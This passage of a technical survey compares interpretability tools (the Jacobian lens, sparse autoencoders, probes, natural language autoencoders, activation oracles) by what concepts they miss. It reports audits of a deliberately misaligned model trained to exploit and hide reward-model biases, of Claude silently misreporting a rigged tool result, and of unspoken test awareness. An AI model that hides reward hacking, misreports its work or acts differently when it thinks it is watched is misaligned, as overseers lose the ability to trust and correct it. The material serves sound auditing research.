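The remainder can be important even if it acts through the J-space. If it causes a later layer to write "France" into the J-space, it is an earlier cause of the answer. This omission is fairly harmless for someone reading the lens, because the concept should become readable before it affects the output, though it may appear some layers late.

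In the experiment with blended country names, the J-space part of the activation had mostly settled on one country about halfway through the model, while the rest was often still about midway between countries. Further on, both parts had settled. This delay doesn't establish which part leads, because layers only add to the residual stream, so traces of the blended input can persist in the rest of the activation after the model has settled on a country.

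### Tests that score words

Both tests measure how the two parts affect the words Claude produces. The researchers built the J-lens vectors from average effects on words. The remainder is what is left after gradient pursuit removes the best-fitting of these vectors, so its small effect on which word Claude reports is unsurprising.

The two-step test is less circular. When replacing China with France changes "Beijing" to "Paris", some later computation must have retrieved the new country's capital. The definition of the lens does not guarantee that this computation would use the J-space component rather than the remainder.

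Neither test covers tasks that seem to bypass the J-space, such as breaking lines or continuing a passage in Spanish. To apply the same split to the Spanish task, researchers could derive a vector for Spanish from Spanish texts, replace only its remainder with the remainder of a French vector throughout a passage, and let Claude continue. If Claude switched to French, this would show that the remainder, which hardly affects verbal report, controls the language of the text. If Claude continued in Spanish, the vector might be wrong, or Claude might choose its words without a single representation of the language.

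Outside Anthropic, there is one informal report of this kind of effect, a forum comment by Viswanath, an interpretability researcher. He wrote that he had split concept vectors in the same way on Llama-70B. When he injected the part outside the J-space, the model denied having any implanted thought, but he found that this part still had a causal effect. A forum comment is weak evidence, and Llama-70B differs from Claude. But the comment describes the case that would worry an auditor most, where a concept affects the model but appears in neither the lens's output nor the model's own report.

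### Most of the influence on the output

The remainder of one concept vector is a small part of what the lens leaves out of a whole activation. To trace the rest, Gurnee and colleagues built attribution graphs, diagrams that show how strongly each part of an activation contributes to later parts and to the output. They made each selected J-lens vector a node and grouped everything else at that layer and position into a remainder node. They calculated the connections from derivatives, holding attention patterns fixed. Most of the influence on the output passed through the remainder nodes.

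Their graph of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 shows what can be lost in this way. It has nodes for 21, 42 and 49, and a "doubled" node that feeds into 42 along with 21. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed Claude's answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7, so the node represents something Claude uses. But the 2 in the prompt has no node of its own and contributes only through the remainder at its position. The named nodes show that Claude doubles something, but not how the digit 2 led it to do so.

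The remainder can dominate these graphs and still do badly in the swaps because the two methods measure different things. A swap tests whether changing one concept produces a particular change in the answer. The graph counts everything that contributes to the output, including grammar, formatting and copied text as well as the intermediate concepts. Derivatives also miss thresholds and saturation, as they do in the lens, so a large share of the influence doesn't prove that changing the remainder would change the output. But the graphs are evidence against treating the remainder's 5 percent success in verbal report as a measure of its importance to the model.

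### Signs that the workspace is wider than the lens

How can a component with a quarter of a vector's length have more effect than the rest? Part of the answer may lie in how the model's layers respond to it. Each layer has an MLP block, the part that processes information already at the current position. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions of equal length into these blocks and compared the size of the output with the output for random directions:

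gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ ÷ median ‖MLP(random direction)‖

J-lens vectors have a gain of about 1 before the workspace layers and up to about 10 within them, while the directions individual neurons write to have a gain near 1 throughout. As a rough illustration, a component with length 0.25 and a gain of 10 would produce an output of 2.5, while a remainder with length 0.97 and a gain of 1 would produce 0.97. This assumes that output grows in proportion to length and that the remainder behaves like a random direction, and neither assumption is safe. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that the gain may differ in a real activation, where other content is present.

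Gurnee and colleagues then measured the gain of SAE features, grouped by how sharply each feature aligned with a few J-lens vectors. The least aligned half had gains near 1, and better-aligned groups had higher gains. In the early workspace layers, the best-aligned 1 percent had higher gains than the J-lens vectors themselves. They take this as evidence that the lens only partly captures the true workspace. If the model amplifies workspace content, the SAE features it amplifies more than typical J-lens vectors may lie closer to the directions it actually uses. Unlike a J-lens vector, which has to stand for one token, an SAE feature can stand for a concept that no token names exactly.

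SAE features might have high gains simply because they resemble the activations the blocks normally receive. The autoencoder learns its directions from real activations, and the model's weights developed to process those same activations. This resemblance can't fully explain the high gains, since the least aligned features come from the same training and have gains near 1. But it could explain why the top group has higher gains than the J-lens vectors, which come from averaged derivatives and are probably least accurate in the early workspace layers.

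The model's weights give some support to the wider-workspace reading. The researchers divided SAE features into six equal groups by how closely they align with J-lens vectors. For each neuron, they then found the feature most similar to the weights with which it reads the residual stream. By chance, each group would contain the best match for about 17 percent of neurons. In the early workspace layers, the most aligned group contained the best match for up to 42 percent, compared with 6 percent for the least aligned group. So a large share of neurons read from directions that are similar but not identical to J-lens vectors. To test whether these features approximate the workspace better than J-lens vectors do, researchers could swap concepts along them and compare the results with J-lens swaps for the same concepts.

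### Comparing two candidate workspaces

If the J-space is one approximation of a wider workspace, researchers need a way to tell whether another candidate covers more of it. Gurnee and colleagues propose a distance for this purpose. Let F and G be two candidates, such as the J-space and a version that also has vectors for phrases. For an activation x, let d_F(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point in F, and define d_G(x) in the same way. The one-sided distance from F to G is

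D(F → G) = √( 𝔼[ max(0, d_G(x) − d_F(x))² ] )

where the average runs over activations that the model actually produces. It counts only the activations that F approximates better than G does. If G contains all of F, there are none, and the distance is zero.

Suppose three activations have these distances:

| Text behind the activation | Distance to F | Distance to G |
|---|---|---|
| A spider's web | 3 | 3 |
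| A black hole | 5 | 2 |
| A cup of coffee | 4 | 5 |

F does better only on the coffee text, by 1, so D(F → G) is √(1/3), or about 0.6. G does better only on the black hole text, by 3, so D(G → F) is √(9/3), or about 1.7. G covers most of what F covers, but F leaves out much more of what G covers.

Two candidates can have this difference even when they explain the same average share of variance. Suppose F explains 36 percent of the variance of activations on science texts and none on legal texts, G does the reverse, and the two kinds of text are equally common. Both candidates then explain 18 percent on average. If every activation has length 1, the distances are 0.8 where a candidate works and 1 where it doesn't, and the one-sided distance is about 0.14 in both directions. These nonzero one-sided distances show that each candidate captures activations that the other misses.

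Gurnee and colleagues offer the distance as a way to make such comparisons in principle, but report no values for it. Researchers could use it to measure how much better the J-space approximates Claude's activations when they add vectors for phrases to those for single tokens. This would indicate what the vocabulary leaves out, though only relative to the phrases they thought to add.

Even then, the distance depends only on how well each candidate fits, not on which content it captures. Suppose every activation consists of a component of 3 along a "spider" direction and a component of 3 along a perpendicular "fear" direction. A candidate that contains only the spider component and one that contains only the fear component are both at distance 3 from every activation, so the distance between the two candidates is zero, although one would show "spider" and the other "fear".

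Adding vectors to the J-space, even random ones, can only bring it closer to the activations, so a larger dictionary will make the J-space look more complete even if the new vectors mean nothing. Researchers would have to compare any gain from adding phrases with the gain from adding the same number of random vectors, and then swap along the phrases' directions to test whether the model uses them.

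## What sparse autoencoders, probes and text decoders miss

A lens's dictionary can contain more than tokens or phrases that someone wrote down. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from a model's activations, so it can have an entry for a concept that no token names. Probes start from labelled examples, and text decoders write whole sentences. All three methods can show concepts that the Jacobian lens leaves out, but they also miss concepts, for different reasons.

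### Concepts too rare for a dictionary

Each feature i of an SAE has an encoder vector kᵢ, which determines how strongly the feature responds to an activation h, and a decoder vector vᵢ, which it contributes to the rebuilt activation ĥ:

ĥ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, with aᵢ = f(kᵢ · h)

The function f sets most of the strengths aᵢ to zero. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) studied an SAE with about 32,000 features for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, so there are more than forty features per dimension.

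Training adjusts the vectors to reduce a loss. One common version, for strengths that can't be negative, is

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty of λ for each active feature, so that the SAE describes each activation with only a few features.

Training minimizes the average loss, so a feature's contribution is measured across the whole training corpus. Suppose one feature would remove 1 unit of squared error from one activation in 10,000, and another would remove 0.05 units from one in 100. Averaged over all activations, the first removes 0.0001 units and the second removes 0.0005. If the dictionary has room for only one, training favors the second, although the first removes twenty times as much error where it applies.

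An auditing experiment in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the possible consequences of missing a concept. It used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. They had trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent, itself a language model, then had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known biases.

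In an earlier version of this test, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the misaligned model and failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their SAE on generic text, and it did not reliably improve the agents' success in any configuration. It had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them, so an auditor could use it to see what the model was doing but not why.

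The Jacobian lens did better on a model with the same kind of hidden goal. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that it showed "reward" and "bias". Both are ordinary words, and the lens has a vector for every token, however rarely the model uses the concept when processing the corpus. The lens would have had less of an advantage if there were no common word for the concept.

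The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, contains whatever the features fail to rebuild. To check whether the error matters, researchers can run the model on ĥ in place of h and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. But like the training loss, this measure is an average over tokens, so it can hide a large error on a rare token. If a missing concept raises the loss by 5 on one token in 10,000, the average rises by 0.0005, which is too small to notice.

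### Features with silent exceptions

An SAE can also miss a concept that its dictionary has a feature for. Suppose an activation about a spider has a component of 1 along each of two perpendicular directions, one for "animal" and one for whatever is specific to spiders. An SAE with a feature for each direction would use both at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the second feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same activation without the "animal" feature, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the penalty without making the reconstruction worse.

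A sparse autoencoder's "animal" feature can activate on horses and ants but not on spiders, because the "spider" feature also represents the animal component. Researchers call this feature absorption. It is hard to notice, since the "animal" feature may pass dozens of spot checks before someone tries a spider. Ablating the "animal" feature would also mislead researchers, because it would leave the animal component of the spider activation in place.

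Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained with a penalty on active features, which can lead a "spider" feature to take over the role of an "animal" feature. The Jacobian lens computes the vector for each token separately, so "spider" cannot take over the score for "animal". However, the lens produces lists full of near-synonyms, which an SAE tends to avoid.

### Reading a feature through later layers

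SAE features come without labels. Researchers often label a feature by collecting texts that activate it strongly. A method that takes less compute is to apply the logit lens to the feature's decoder vector and list the tokens whose scores it raises. This captures only the feature's direct effect, the part that travels unchanged through the residual stream to the output. It misses how the feature changes the output through its effects on later layers.

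The *Query Lens* method adds these indirect effects. Each later attention or MLP block k adds its response to the stream, so a small change passing through it is multiplied by I + Jₖ, where I leaves the change as it is and Jₖ is the derivative of the block's response. For n later blocks, the token scores are

scores = W_U (I + Jₙ) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁) v

With two blocks, the product expands to I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁, one term for each route to the output. If J₁ and J₂ were the numbers 0.5 and 2, the total would be 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 4.5, and the logit lens would include only the first term, 1. After the first layer of GPT-2 Small, 22 blocks remain, so there are about 4.2 million (2²²) routes, and the logit lens includes only one of them.

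Lee and colleagues calculate the derivatives on a reference input, whereas the Jacobian lens averages them over a corpus. They also apply a version of the method to the encoder vector, working backwards to find the input tokens that would activate the feature.

In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the logit lens describes one feature with "resil", "Haram", "biologist" and a string of angle brackets, while *Query Lens* describes the same feature with "forestry", "deforestation", "WWF" and "zoo". Someone who relied on the logit lens would probably have dismissed the feature as noise.

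To test the lists more systematically, Lee and colleagues increased each feature's strength in 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. The output score is the share of those tokens that appear in a method's top 25. For the input score, they took at least 20 sentences per feature, found the token in each that activated the feature most, and counted how many of these tokens the method had listed. The table compares methods applied to the same vector, using the decoder vector for the output score and the encoder vector for the input score.

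| Model | Output, logit lens | Output, Query Lens | Input, logit lens | Input, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 15.2% | 7.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 10.6% | 0.7% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% | 1.9% | 21.7% |

The gains are large on the input side but modest on the output side, where the confidence intervals of the two methods overlap for the two larger models. Even at its best output score, the method named about four of the 25 tokens the feature promoted, and in Gemma-3-1B it named about two. The scores also fall as the number of layers between the feature and the output grows, so an early feature's list of words still omits much of its effect on the output.

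Thresholds could explain some of this gap, since a strong increase in a feature can switch on processing that a derivative doesn't detect. But Lee and colleagues also tried setting a feature's strength to a fixed value and measuring the change in the output scores, and this did no better. Perhaps a feature promotes different words in different contexts, in which case no single list of 25 would describe it well.

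One study suggests that each later layer reads only a small part of a feature, through a "channel". For pairs of layers in GPT-2 Small, the study fitted maps from features to the later layer's response, restricting each map to 64 dimensions. Maps into the same later layer had much more in common than maps into different layers. This is only indirect evidence for separate reading channels, because the comparison used the maps' column spaces, which describe what a layer writes in response. The row spaces would describe what it reads. If the idea is right, one word list per feature hides differences in how the layers use it.

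### Unlabelled nodes in attribution graphs

SAE features can also be the nodes of an attribution graph. The features don't reconstruct the activation exactly, so researchers add an error node at each layer and position to represent the difference. If two features contribute 3 and 2 to an answer's score and the error nodes contribute 5, the features account for half of the score. Error nodes have no labels, and researchers usually don't trace what produced them, so readers can't follow a chain of reasoning back past one.

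The J-lens graphs of Claude's arithmetic had remainder nodes for what the lens didn't capture, and most of the influence on the output passed through them. An SAE with a large dictionary may leave a smaller remainder, but even a small remainder can hide the step that matters, for example when the missing feature is rare.

In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Using a graph, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that features for "ends with 91" were active while Claude was still reading the question, and that these outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result. A text decoder's output had already given the same account, and had also included deception at the moment Claude misreported the result. The graph supports the account of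 the arithmetic, but the researchers report no such support for the deception.

### Probes find what someone asks for

To build a probe, a researcher needs examples with and without a property, so they must suspect that property beforehand. Even an accurate probe for tense would not have revealed the misaligned model's focus on reward-model bias. But the researcher can probe for any property, including one that has no corresponding token or SAE feature.

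Most probes are linear, so they find a property only if a flat boundary separates the examples that have it from those that don't. Suppose two numbers in the activation are each +1 or −1, and the property is present when they differ. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, but a later layer with a nonlinear unit could detect the property perfectly. A more flexible probe could also detect it, but might learn to calculate it from other information.

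Control tasks test for that. The researcher gives every word a random label, so that "spider" is always A and "ant" always B, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels reflect nothing the model could have learned, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing which label goes with which word. The measure of interest is

selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the random labels

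A probe with 97 percent accuracy on parts of speech and 92 percent on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how the model organizes grammar. A probe with 94 percent on parts of speech and 60 percent on random labels would provide much better evidence. High selectivity still doesn't show that the model uses the property, so researchers turn to removal tests such as amnesic probing.

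Removal tests can also miss a property that the model uses. If a model stores the number of legs in two places, removing only one copy may leave every answer unchanged. In the example with two numbers that differ, a linear removal method would find nothing to remove, because neither number alone predicts the property. The model's answers would stay the same, and the researcher might conclude that it ignores the property.

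A probe can still find information that the model doesn't put into words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which a linear probe predicts whether a model's answer is correct, while the model's written confidence gives almost no information about correctness. Miao and Ungar found that the direction for written confidence is almost unrelated to the direction for correctness. A lens that reads what a model is ready to say could easily miss the correctness direction.

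### Turning an activation into a paragraph

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces text without anyone asking it a question. It consists of two models, which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. The two train together to minimize the average of

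‖h − reconstructor(explanation)‖²

This objective doesn't require readable text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbalizer to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This stage typically brings the explained variance to 30–40 percent, and the joint training then raises it to 60–80 percent.

The explanations can contain plans and suspicions that never appear in the model's output. After Claude read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the explanation mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers replaced the words about rabbits with words about mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to Claude's activation. The edit changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, which is fair evidence that the rhyme in the explanation corresponds to something Claude uses.

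An NLA's explanation includes concepts that improve the reconstruction, so the size of a concept's component matters more than its effect on behavior. The J-space accounts for little of an activation's variance but contains most of what Claude can report. An NLA could in principle explain 80 percent of the variance and mention none of that content. NLAs often do mention it, as examples like the rabbit show, but a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee this.

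A test of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, provides rare evidence about omissions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and counted a response as aware if the explanation for any of those tokens indicated awareness. On ten of sixteen evaluations, they found awareness in more than 5 percent of responses. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in its output. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4 percent, from two transcripts, both about designing evaluations.

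On the blackmail test, however, Claude stated its suspicion of being tested more often than the explanations showed it. Sampling explains part of this. If the remark took up 1 percent of a response, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it about 60 percent of the time. But explanations of the tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test either. Claude can use attention to look back at what it has written, so those activations may not have needed to contain the suspicion. The NLA reads one activation at a time and would miss anything the model keeps elsewhere.

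The choice of layer also matters. On the misaligned Haiku 3.5, explanations from an NLA just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, sometimes naming the fictional Oxford study. Explanations from NLAs two thirds of the way through didn't, though they often mentioned particular biases. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extended the method to several layers and positions. Together with other changes, this improved results on auditing tasks such as detecting that a hint had misled a model.

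With the middle-layer NLA, agents could identify the root cause without access to training data, whereas the SAE had not helped in that setting. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights also contained the invented study. When it mentioned known biases after being given an activation from a chocolate recipe, the idea might have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights. Researchers could check by giving the same NLA activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing the same recipe. If it still mentioned known biases, the verbalizer's weights would be the better explanation. Either result would help an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but the output would show that the model was representing the idea while writing the recipe only if the idea came from the activation.

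### Explanations that identify without describing

NLAs also confabulate. One explanation described a text about Korean historical records as citing the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the text never mentioned. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective permits such errors because an explanation can contain enough information to identify the right activation and still describe it wrongly. The chronicle error fits this argument because the name may help the reconstructor find activations about Korean history.

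Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French to test whether they hide a private code. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it seems to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. That rules out one way of misleading the reader, but it doesn't show that the explanations are true.

A reconstruction score also needs a baseline. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares each reconstruction with activations from other texts to measure the similarity expected by chance. A similarity of 0.8 means little if mismatched pairs already reach 0.7. Even with a baseline, a good score for a whole explanation can hide a bad sentence, so the paper also audits explanations claim by claim.

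More training doesn't clearly help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common and stayed at roughly the same rate throughout training. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased with training. Both findings may be right, because one study used Claude and the other used Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, and an unsupported detail need not be false. Bazzani and Mossing report that all their evaluations improved early in training, but that long training could make some auditing results worse.

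Chen attributes part of the problem to the reconstructor making a single guess at the activation for each explanation. Suppose the activations that fit one explanation are +1 half the time and −1 half the time. Those that fit another are 0 three quarters of the time, and +2 and −2 an eighth of the time each. The best single guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so the training objective scores both explanations equally even though they describe different situations. Flow-NLA, the proposed replacement, models the whole distribution of activations that fit an explanation. It kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported details.

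For now, users have to filter the claims themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more often true than specific details, and that claims recurring across neighboring tokens are more often true than isolated ones, so they recommend reading for themes and repetition. This reduces false alarms but adds misses. Users who follow the advice will discard a specific claim that appears at a single token, which might be an invention but might also be the only trace of a bug that Claude noticed on that token.

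### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether that model believes someone is testing it. An oracle shares the probe's main limit, because it usually reveals only what someone asks about. But the user can ask about a new concept without collecting the labelled examples that a new probe would need.

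The oracle can also guess from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording changed evaluation scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. They note that their training data was narrow, so better-trained oracles may do this less often.

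*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies the training questions as one cause, because they may reward guessing when the activation doesn't contain the answer. It proposes creating questions from a model's written reasoning. A second language model splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The answer should be missing from the text of the first part but plausibly present in its activations.

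Users can't easily tell whether an activation oracle's answer is based on the activations or is a guess, because, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* points out, the answer is plain text with no sign of certainty. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree. This makes the oracle's answers more reliable, but it then gives no answer for some concepts it would have named correctly.

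There are few error rates that count omissions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a small test on one prompt, in which Qwen3-8B wrote fourteen details about the film *Her*, three of them wrong. When asked whether the model was confident in each statement, the oracle flagged two of the three errors and one correct statement. Asking the model itself follow-up questions worked about as well, and the researchers didn't take the test further.

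### Where the blind spots overlap

The table sets each tool against the kinds of concept that can fall through.

| Kind of concept | Jacobian lens | SAE | Linear probe | NLA | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no single-token name | Misses it or shows fragments | Can have a feature for it | Can find it from examples | Can describe it in a phrase | Can describe it in a phrase |
| Rare in ordinary text | Can show it if a common word names it | Often has no feature for it | Can find it if someone collects examples | Sometimes shows it | Depends on its training questions |
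| Nobody suspected it | Can show it | Can show it | Misses it | Can show it | Usually misses it |
| Not stored along a direction | Usually misses it | Usually misses it | Misses it | Might read it | Might read it |
| The model can't put it into words | Misses it | Can have a feature for it | Can find it from examples | May miss it | May miss it |

Some of these entries are based more on how the tools work than on measurements. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLAs could read information that isn't stored along directions, but they haven't shown a case. They are also unsure how much the last row limits NLAs. They give the example of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behavior, which may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

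Tools with similar designs are likely to miss the same concepts. The Jacobian lens, the template and oracle lenses, NLAs and activation oracles all express an activation through words a model could produce, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they haven't missed content those words don't express. SAEs and linear probes rely on directions instead of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA explanations and SAE features. This makes the content they share more credible, but it can't show whether both miss something else.

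In their usual form, all of the tools in the table read one activation at a time, so they can miss a concept represented at another position, as happened with the suspicion in the blackmail test. This problem is worse for NLAs because they generate about 500 tokens of explanation per activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes take little enough compute to run on every token, but they only detect properties someone has thought to look for. If the model can't put a concept into words and nobody suspected it, the SAE is the only tool in the table that could find it, and it will have a feature for the concept only if the concept was common enough in its training data.

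## Estimating how often a lens misses

To measure how often a lens misses a concept, researchers need some other way to know which concepts a model is using. The simplest approach is to write prompts whose answers depend on a particular unstated concept, then check whether that concept appears in the lens's readout.

### Prompts with a known intermediate concept

Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of such prompts for Claude, covering two-step facts, associations, multilingual questions, arithmetic with an order of operations, rhyming poetry and typos. For each prompt, they decided in advance which concept Claude should be computing and chose one token position where they would look for it. Every concept had a single-token name that was absent from the prompt and different from the predicted output.

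They measure pass@k, the share of these concepts that appear among the top k tokens at any layer. If Claude uses every concept on the list, pass@10 is the lens's sensitivity with a cut-off of ten.

To avoid choosing one cut-off, the researchers calculated pass@k over a range of values, plotted it against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve. They scaled the area so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If K is the largest cut-off, a concept whose best rank is r contributes

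1 − log r ÷ log K

For instance, if K is 1,000, a concept contributes 1 when ranked first, two thirds when ranked tenth, and one third when ranked hundredth.

This area is good for comparing lenses, but it doesn't measure sensitivity. Suppose one lens ranks half the concepts first and the other half below 1,000th place, while a second lens ranks every concept 32nd. Both have an area of about 0.5, but with a cut-off of ten, the first lens has a sensitivity of 50 percent and the second has a sensitivity of zero.

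The Jacobian lens had the largest area on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and associations but substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the researchers took the readout at a position where the next token was a period or line break, which puts a lens trained to predict the next token at a disadvantage.

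Counting a concept as found if it appears at any layer also gives a lens more chances to succeed by luck. Gurnee and colleagues use 25 layers. If each layer's top ten words were drawn at random from a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, a given word would appear in at least one list about 0.5 percent of the time. Searching 100 token positions as well would raise that to about 39 percent. Real readouts aren't random, and common words turn up more often than rare ones, so the best control is to run the same search on prompts that don't involve the concept.

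The experiments in which Claude copied an unrelated sentence included a control of this kind. When nothing in the prompt mentioned the target, the target almost never ranked first at any layer or position. But a top-ten cut-off would allow more accidental matches.

### Failed swaps and missed readouts

The best-known success rates for the Jacobian lens come from a test on 50 two-step factual prompts. Swapping the intermediate concept for another from the same category made the matching answer rank first in 54 percent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

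With only 50 prompts, these figures are rough. A rate of 70 percent means 35 successes, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 56 to 81 percent. For Haiku's 27 successes, the interval is about 40 to 67 percent. The test is too small to establish whether swaps work better on the larger models.

The 70 percent doesn't measure the lens's sensitivity. A swap can fail even when the concept is at the top of the readout, because the edit was too weak or Claude doesn't know the answer for the replacement. A swap can also succeed when the concept ranks below the cut-off, because the edit changes the activation's coordinates regardless of the concept's rank.

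Counting misses requires knowing, for each prompt, whether the swap succeeded and whether the lens showed the concept. Suppose we know only that the swaps succeeded on 35 of 50 prompts and the lens showed the concept on 45. The five prompts where the lens didn't show it could include anywhere from zero to five of the successful swaps. The lens's sensitivity to concepts whose use the swaps confirmed could therefore be anywhere from 86 to 100 percent.

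Even that range would understate how often the lens misses. If researchers swap J-lens vectors to confirm that the model uses a concept, they will mostly confirm concepts that have accurate J-lens vectors, which are also the ones most likely to appear in the readout. Swapping along directions from another source, such as averaged activations, would give a less biased list of the concepts the model uses.

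Under a top-ten criterion, the Jacobian lens must have missed some of the intermediates in this set, because the template lens found slightly more of them on the same 50 prompts.

### Why the test concepts are easy to find

All these tests use concepts that suit the lens. Each concept has a single-token name, and the researchers chose it because the model should have to work it out to answer. They also knew where to look and which word to look for. An auditor reading an unfamiliar transcript has none of these advantages.

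A lens's overall miss rate depends on what share of the concepts a model uses resemble those in the tests. Suppose a lens shows 90 percent of test-like concepts and 20 percent of all others. If test-like concepts make up 60 percent of what the model uses, the lens's overall sensitivity is 62 percent. If they make up 20 percent, it falls to 34 percent. Nobody knows the real proportions, and the 20 percent figure for other concepts is also hypothetical. A high score on two-step facts therefore can't be used to estimate how often the lens shows plans, motives or concepts without names.

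How often a lens misses also depends on which layers an auditor searches. In the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranks 21 first at around layer 71, and 42 reaches first place about eight layers later. A search through every layer finds both numbers, but an auditor who checked only the top word at layer 71 would miss 42.

Some features of the tests make the lens look worse than it is. A model may reach the answer without the intermediate concept the researchers had in mind, in which case the lens is right not to show it. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* considers this possibility for the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", where the model might combine a general direction for Frenchness with a direction for capital cities and arrive at Paris without a separate step for France. The reviewer thinks this is unlikely for Claude, because swapping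 the intermediate worked better than swapping the answer in the workspace layers. On some Qwen prompts, however, the two swaps worked about equally well, so if the lens didn't show "France" there, that would be weaker evidence of a miss.

In one small experiment, Claude chose the concept instead of the researchers. In seven prompts, the user asked it to think of an item from some category and not reveal it yet. Gurnee and colleagues then searched the readouts on the user's message for the item Claude later named. That item was typically at or near the top. However, the items still came from familiar categories, and the search covered the whole message. Seven prompts provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if the lens had shown the item every time, its true miss rate could be as high as 35 percent.

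### Replications on other models

Most of these results come from Anthropic researchers studying the company's models. The invited reviewer and two collaborators built a Jacobian lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 sequences of text and, according to the review, replicated the paper's core claims. The replication is good evidence that the method isn't limited to Claude, but it doesn't measure how often the lens misses a concept.

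The reviewer also advises anyone testing a new lens to use questions that the model can answer without writing out its reasoning. Counting misses requires this, because a weak model that answers a two-step question wrongly may never have worked out the intermediate concept, in which case the concept's absence from the readout would not be a miss.

*JLence*, an independent reimplementation for four small Qwen and Gemma models, checks the derivatives against the effects of making small changes to the activations and reports agreement to within 1 to 2 percent. This check can catch programming errors, but it can't detect concepts that a correctly computed average leaves out.

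An amateur researcher had much less success with the Jacobian lens on GPT-2. The test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, it did better at only one layer of 23, where the two were practically tied. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference.

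Predicting the next token isn't a fair test of a lens meant to show intermediate steps. On the spider prompt, a lens that showed only "8" would score perfectly, while one that showed "spider" would score lower. The Jacobian lens also predicts Claude's next token poorly, so the GPT-2 result agrees with Anthropic's in this respect.

A further test on GPT-2, which is harder to dismiss, compared the probabilities the two lenses gave to tokens one to five positions ahead. The Jacobian lens should do well on these tokens because its average includes later output. But at layer 9 of the small model, it gave them probabilities several thousand times lower than the logit lens did. Part of the gap could come from the scale of the scores, since the Jacobian lens isn't constructed to produce realistic probabilities. The test also still scores words that appear in the text, whereas an intermediate concept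 may never appear there. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about using the Jacobian lens on small models, especially GPT-2, where the logit lens works unusually well.

To test for misses, someone would need two-step questions that GPT-2 answers correctly, and the small version may not answer enough of them.

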